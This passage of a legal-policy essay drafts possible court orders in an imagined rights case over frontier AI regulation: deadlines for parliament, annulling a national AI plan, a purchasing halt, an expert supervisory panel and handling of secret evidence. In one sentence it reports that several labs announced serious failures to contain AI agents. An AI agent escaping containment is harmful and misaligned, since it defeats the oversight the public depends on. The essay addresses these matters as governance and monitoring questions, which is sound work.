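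### A deadline for parliament

Bookman (2023), in *Catalytic Climate Litigation*, describes rights-based climate cases as attempts to start a political process that leads to more ambitious policy across the whole government. Roach doubts that lawsuits are the best remedy for climate change, but thinks they can make governments, companies and the media listen. Both views favour an order that forces parliament to decide and makes few of the decisions for it:

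> The AI Planning Act violates Article 8 because it lets developers build and release dangerous models without an outside check. The Act stays in force. By 1 March 2029 parliament must pass a law that settles:
>
> - which capabilities count as dangerous, or who decides this and by what criteria;
> - who, independently of the developer, checks models for them, including models the developer uses only internally;
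> - what the developer must do if a model has them;
> - how often the regulator must review the rules, with a minimum of once a year.
>
> The government must report to the court on the bill's progress on 1 September 2028. If no such law is in force by 1 March 2029, every developer offering a frontier model in the country must follow the safety policy it had published by 1 January 2027, and the science ministry must enforce that policy until parliament acts.

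The last sentence is a fallback rule, which the German climate order lacked. Like the German rule on civil servants' pay, it relies on standards that already exist. The 2027 date stops companies from weakening their policies while the case continues. The rule would bind companies that were not parties to the case, so the court should invite them to comment before it decides. It would not affect a company that had published no policy, and in other countries developers might respond by promising less.

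Parliament would have to decide how much to write into the law itself. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay by two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), warns against fixing definitions in statutes. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, but if it had become law, that threshold would have been out of date within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for the model it was built on. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator define frontier models, because it can change a definition much faster than a legislature can.

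The German court took the opposite position in *Neubauer*, insisting that parliament make the main decisions in public. The two positions are compatible if parliament sets criteria and the regulator applies them, which the German court also allowed. The case for delegating is stronger in AI than in climate policy, because a list of dangerous capabilities fixed years ahead would probably omit the ones that mattered, whereas factory owners need to know their emissions limits years ahead.

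The law could also contain rules that take effect only once a stated condition is met. LawAI (2026) proposes an "automatability trigger", under which a safety rule starts to apply once AI can do the compliance work cheaply. Its example is a ban on exporting models with certain risky capabilities. The ban would begin a month after the US commerce secretary found that an automated system could identify such models for no more than $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1%.

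Even with those error rates, most alarms could be false. Suppose the ban covers 1 in 1,000 models and officials check 100,000. The system would catch 99 of the 100 covered models but would also flag 999 of the others, about nine in ten of all the models flagged. LawAI accepts that its draft has a different weakness, because nothing in it forces the secretary to make a finding. A court could partly solve this by ordering the minister to publish a reasoned decision every three months.

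More fundamentally, a court that has found a rights violation can hardly let protection wait until it is cheap. LawAI argues that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous. This may not hold for biology, since a model could be good at explaining how to grow a virus but bad at checking other models. Conditional rules would make more sense for the most expensive duties, with basic testing starting at once.

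Parliament might still miss the deadline, as Korea's did, or pass a law with little in it. Bookman's theory depends on politicians wanting to act once a court gives them a reason, as some did in Germany in 2021. If both main parties in the imagined state see the developer as a national asset, neither may want to finish the process the court starts. Lozada Gomez and Çalı note that officials have sometimes carried out climate orders properly only after a change of government.

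### Annulling the plan and asking for reasons

In many countries, rights cannot play the part that Bookman describes, because courts do not let claimants use them in this way. Bookman suggests relying on framework statutes instead. These are laws that set up a process, such as regular plans, and leave most of the measures for later. The Planning Act is one, so the court could quash the plan made under it:

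> The court annuls the AI plan of 2026 with effect from 1 October 2028, and the government must keep carrying it out until then. By that date the government must adopt a new plan, after a public consultation of at least six weeks. For each danger that officials consider serious, the new plan must give their best estimate of how likely the danger is and how bad it could be, with any doubts. It must state what the government will do about the danger, by when, and which minister is responsible. It must also state which measures outside experts recommended and the government rejected, and why, as well as what evidence would make the government change course. If the government misses the date, the responsible minister must explain the delay in court within 14 days.

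A judge can check all this without knowing which safeguards are best. The written explanation may also help later claimants. If ministers write that a model could soon help a beginner make a pathogen, and that they intend to do nothing until 2030, they can no longer say they did not know of the danger. But their lawyers will see this too and may persuade them to write less candidly.

The seven-month delay deals with the gap that annulling a plan can leave. Even a vague plan may be the basis for a small testing team's budget, which the team could lose if the plan were annulled immediately. The English High Court avoided the problem by leaving the net zero strategy in place. The drawback is that the inadequate plan stays in force a little longer.

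Compliance on paper, like Colombia's consultations about deforestation, is the more serious danger, and AI could make it easier. LawAI cites law professor Paul Ohm's prediction that automation will bring the cost of complying with regulation close to zero. If a ministry can produce 300 detailed pages in an afternoon, the detail no longer shows that anyone has thought about the problem. Judges who adopted the Irish test of whether an interested reader could assess the plan might approve a document that no minister had read.

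The court could ask for results that are harder to make up, such as how many models officials tested, what they found and what a developer changed afterwards. An outside expert could repeat one test chosen at random. The English approach also helps, because courts there examine what the minister knew when approving the plan.

### Stopping permits and purchases

Ordering a private company to stop training models would require a legal basis that the imagined state does not have. The court can more easily stop the state from adding to the risk by its own decisions:

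> From 1 April 2028, no public body may start using a frontier model released after that date, and no authority may approve the developer's second data centre, until binding rules on dangerous capabilities are in force. Public bodies may keep using their existing models and install security updates. The halt does not apply to hospitals, emergency services or cyber-defence. Anyone affected may ask for a further exemption, and the court will decide within ten working days. The halt ends on 30 September 2028. The court will review it on 1 September and may extend it by up to three months at a time if the government has no good reason for its delay.

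The halt would put pressure on the government and the developer, who are best placed to end it. The government wants the data centre, and the developer, which might otherwise lobby against regulation, would have a reason to want rules quickly. Unlike in the Brussels building freeze, the court could extend the halt, so the government could not wait for it to end.

The halt would do much less to reduce the risk directly. The developer could rent computing power abroad and keep selling to private customers, and residents could still use foreign models. A data centre can also run weather forecasts and medical research. The government would fairly ask how keeping new translation software out of the tax office protects anyone from a biological weapon. The court would have to answer that the state should not encourage an activity it has failed to regulate, which is a weaker justification than preventing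 a particular harm.

It might also turn out that the halt was unnecessary. Suppose it costs the country €2 million a week, or €52 million over 26 weeks, and that a serious AI disaster would cost €10 billion. The halt would then be worth its cost only if it lowered the chance of a disaster by at least

€52 million ÷ €10 billion = 0.52 percentage points.

Nobody could show that a freeze on permits and purchases does this. If exemptions cut the cost to €100,000 a week, the figure falls to 0.026 points, which is more plausible but still impossible to prove. The court should therefore choose the cheapest halt that still pressures the government.

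Winter and Bullock add that powerful AI might prevent disasters such as a pandemic, and that if democracies restrict innovation, research will continue in authoritarian states. Both points are stronger objections to a general ban on development than to a six-month pause in one government's purchases. A halt could also be abused for political ends. Winter and Bullock think the US government misused wartime and national security powers in 2026 to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute, by shutting it out of defence supply chains or threatening to. A halt that covered only one company could be used to punish it in the same way, so the ban on purchases should apply to every developer, and judges rather than ministers should grant the exemptions.

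India's power-line order, which also required companies to bury existing lines within a year, shows why the end date matters. Lozada Gomez and Çalı describe the problem it created as "reverse burdens of inertia", a phrase from the legal scholar Rosalind Dixon, meaning that once a strong order is in place, the people it harms have to get it changed. If a halt expires by itself, those who want to keep it have to get it extended.

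### Supervision with an expert panel

The court could also combine any of these orders with regular checks. In France the judges could rely on the High Council on Climate, but the imagined state has no such body for AI, so the court would have to ask for one:

> By 1 May 2028 the government must appoint an expert panel and give it a budget for its own tests. The government and the claimants each choose two members, and these four choose a chair. Members must declare any work for an AI company in the past five years and may not hold shares in one. Every three months, starting on 1 August 2028, the panel must report to the court on which dangers have grown, whether the government's measures are working and which recommendations are urgent. The government must reply within three weeks. If by the next report it has neither acted on an urgent recommendation nor given a good reason for not doing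 so, the responsible minister must appear in court, and the court may impose a penalty payment. Supervision ends on 1 May 2030 unless the court extends it.

The panel should assess the government's work and leave ministries to carry it out. Pakistan's climate commission did some of both, which made its figures on completed actions harder to trust.

The panel would need qualified people, who are scarce. Winter and Bullock report that American and European authorities struggle to hire AI experts because companies can offer many times a government salary. They suggest a reserve of private-sector specialists whom officials could call on in an emergency. Because of this scarcity, the draft requires members to declare their past work for AI companies but does not disqualify them for it. A strict ban might leave nobody who understood the models.

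Access is another obstacle, because the developer is not a party to the case and no law requires it to admit the panel. The government has some bargaining power as a customer, and could refuse to renew its contracts unless the developer agreed to inspections. A reporting duty set by parliament would be more reliable and need not be burdensome. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

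Mandatory accident reports would be especially useful to the panel, which might otherwise learn of an accident from the newspapers. On 24 August 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argued that voluntary reports had proved insufficient and called for mandatory ones, with powers to investigate. In the preceding weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had announced serious failures to contain AI agents.

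### How far AI moves during a lawsuit

Kinniment and colleagues found that AI time horizons (the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate) double every 3.6 months. The table shows how many doublings at that rate would fit into the time that climate claimants waited for a first binding order.

| Case | From the first formal step to the first order | Months | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
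| *Neubauer* | November 2018 to March 2021 | 28 | 8 |
| *Urgenda* | November 2012 to June 2015 | 31 | 9 |
| Grande-Synthe | November 2018 to July 2021 | 32 | 9 |
| Korean climate case | March 2020 to August 2024 | 53 | 15 |
| Klimaatzaak | June 2015 to November 2023 | 101 | 28 |

The imagined case takes 14 months, less than any of these, but parliament then has another year to act. Over those 26 months, the length of tasks that public models can complete would double about seven times if the trend continued. It was up to 27 hours in November 2026, and would be about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work, by parliament's deadline. A law designed around the evidence in the original claim would be of little use.

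Researchers disagree about how literally to take this trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every reanalysis, so 26 months would contain between six and a half and eight doublings. The time horizons are less certain, and one plausible kind of error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that it was much easier for AI to progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

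Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that work inside AI companies looks nothing like these charts. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, he calculates that the task lengths extrapolated from the benchmark are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if performance on real work improved at the same rate as the benchmark, it would lag the charts by only 18 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. If that continues, courts have more time than the table suggests. Even then, if a judgment took eight years, as in Belgium, developers would have replaced the technology it concerned many times.

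### Interim orders, early enforcement and review

An interim order applies while a case is still pending. The court in the example could have made one in early 2027:

> Within 21 days the government must ask the developer for the results of its safety tests and pass them to the court in confidence. It must preserve its own records on the subject. It must give the court 14 days' notice before approving the data centre or signing a new contract for a frontier model.

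Interim orders are better for collecting information than for stopping projects. An interim order to provide information would do the state very little harm if the claimants later lost. An order to halt a project would be much riskier, because the judges would not yet have heard the evidence. English courts also often require someone who wants an interim injunction to promise compensation in case the order proves wrong, and few campaign groups could afford to make that promise.

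Provisional enforceability would save even more time if the case had started in a lower court. In *Urgenda*, four and a half years passed between the first judgment and the last, enough for 15 doublings. The Dutch government had to obey at once but made poor use of that time. In the Bonaire case, however, the deadline has kept running during the appeal. The rule works best for orders whose effects can be reversed if a higher court overturns them. Parliament can repeal a law and the government can dissolve a panel, but nobody can make a trade secret confidential again after it is published.

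The judgment itself should also say when the court will look at it again. If it does so every three months, time horizons will less than double between reviews at the current rate. The court could add a clause for sudden changes:

> The panel must report within 14 days if a developer has a serious accident or weakens its safety policy, or if the best model the panel tests can complete tasks four times as long as the best model in its last report could.

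Winter and Bullock call rules with such triggers if-then commitments. Tying the trigger to a ratio matters because of the measurement errors that ErnestScribbler describes. If the panel overestimates every time horizon by the same factor, a trigger set at 100 hours will go off too early, but the ratio between two reports will stay the same. The trigger would still miss a model that became more dangerous without being able to complete longer tasks, for example by learning more about viruses.

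Faster court orders will not help a state that has no staff to carry them out. Winter and Bullock point out that recruiting experts, arranging secure tests and designing flexible legal powers take years. They also warn against acting too early on a poor forecast. In 1992 the US Congress regulated home audio recording, and the spread of personal computers soon made most of the law obsolete. They therefore think governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while spending very large sums on information, testing and expertise.

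That advice is for governments free to choose their policy. A court that has found a violation cannot accept preparation as a complete answer, because a ministry can go on preparing indefinitely. But the court could order the preparation first, with staged deadlines like those Lozada Gomez and Çalı recommend for climate cases. The government might have three months to appoint staff, nine to start testing and twelve to put rules into force. If the work stalled, the court would find out after three months instead of a year.

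### What judges can understand

Few judges could tell whether a test of a model's biological knowledge was any good. But they decide technical cases about patents, medicines and nuclear plants, usually with the help of experts. Many of the questions in these draft orders are also ordinary legal ones, such as whether the minister read the officials' advice or whether parliament passed a law by the deadline.

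Brazil gives judges more support than most countries do. Its Supreme Court has a special unit, NUPEC, for complex cases with large economic and social effects. According to Lozada Gomez and Çalı, the unit helps the judges recognise such cases, sets up "monitoring rooms" to follow them and develops indicators of whether the ordered measures work. A similar unit could read the panel's reports and tell the judges which disagreements matter.

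Support of this kind cannot settle questions on which the experts disagree. If two members of the panel thought a model was safe and three did not, the court would have no good reason to side with the majority on the science. It could still require the minister to explain which view the government accepted, why, and what would happen if that view was wrong.

Courts can also lose public support by doing too much. Bookman, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in a study for International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, find that climate litigation can improve transparency, participation and oversight, but warn of a backlash and over-reliance on courts. If the imagined government's supporters came to see AI safety as imposed by judges, the next parliament might repeal the rules. An order to explain a policy carries less of this risk than an order to halt, because it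 is difficult to campaign against requiring a government to give reasons.

### Keeping secrets without hiding the evidence

Some evidence about frontier models is dangerous to publish. A full report on how a model helped testers design a pathogen could help someone else design one, and details of a training method could help a competitor.

Winter and Bullock distinguish between transparency requirements, under which companies publish information, and reporting requirements, under which they give it only to the government. The court could use both by having the panel write a full report for the judges and a shorter one for the public. This would protect secrets, but the claimants could not challenge evidence they had not seen. In British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate can examine secret material for the excluded party. The lawyer normally cannot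 discuss the material with that party after seeing it, so this only partly solves the problem.

A useful addition comes from METR's agreement with Anthropic for its November 2026 study, which let Anthropic remove confidential information but let METR disclose the removals and whether the findings depended on what was removed. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If the panel provided a similar table, the claimants would at least know what kind of evidence was missing and could ask the judges to look at it again. But the court itself should decide what to remove, because a developer or a ministry may want to hide failures as well as confidential information.
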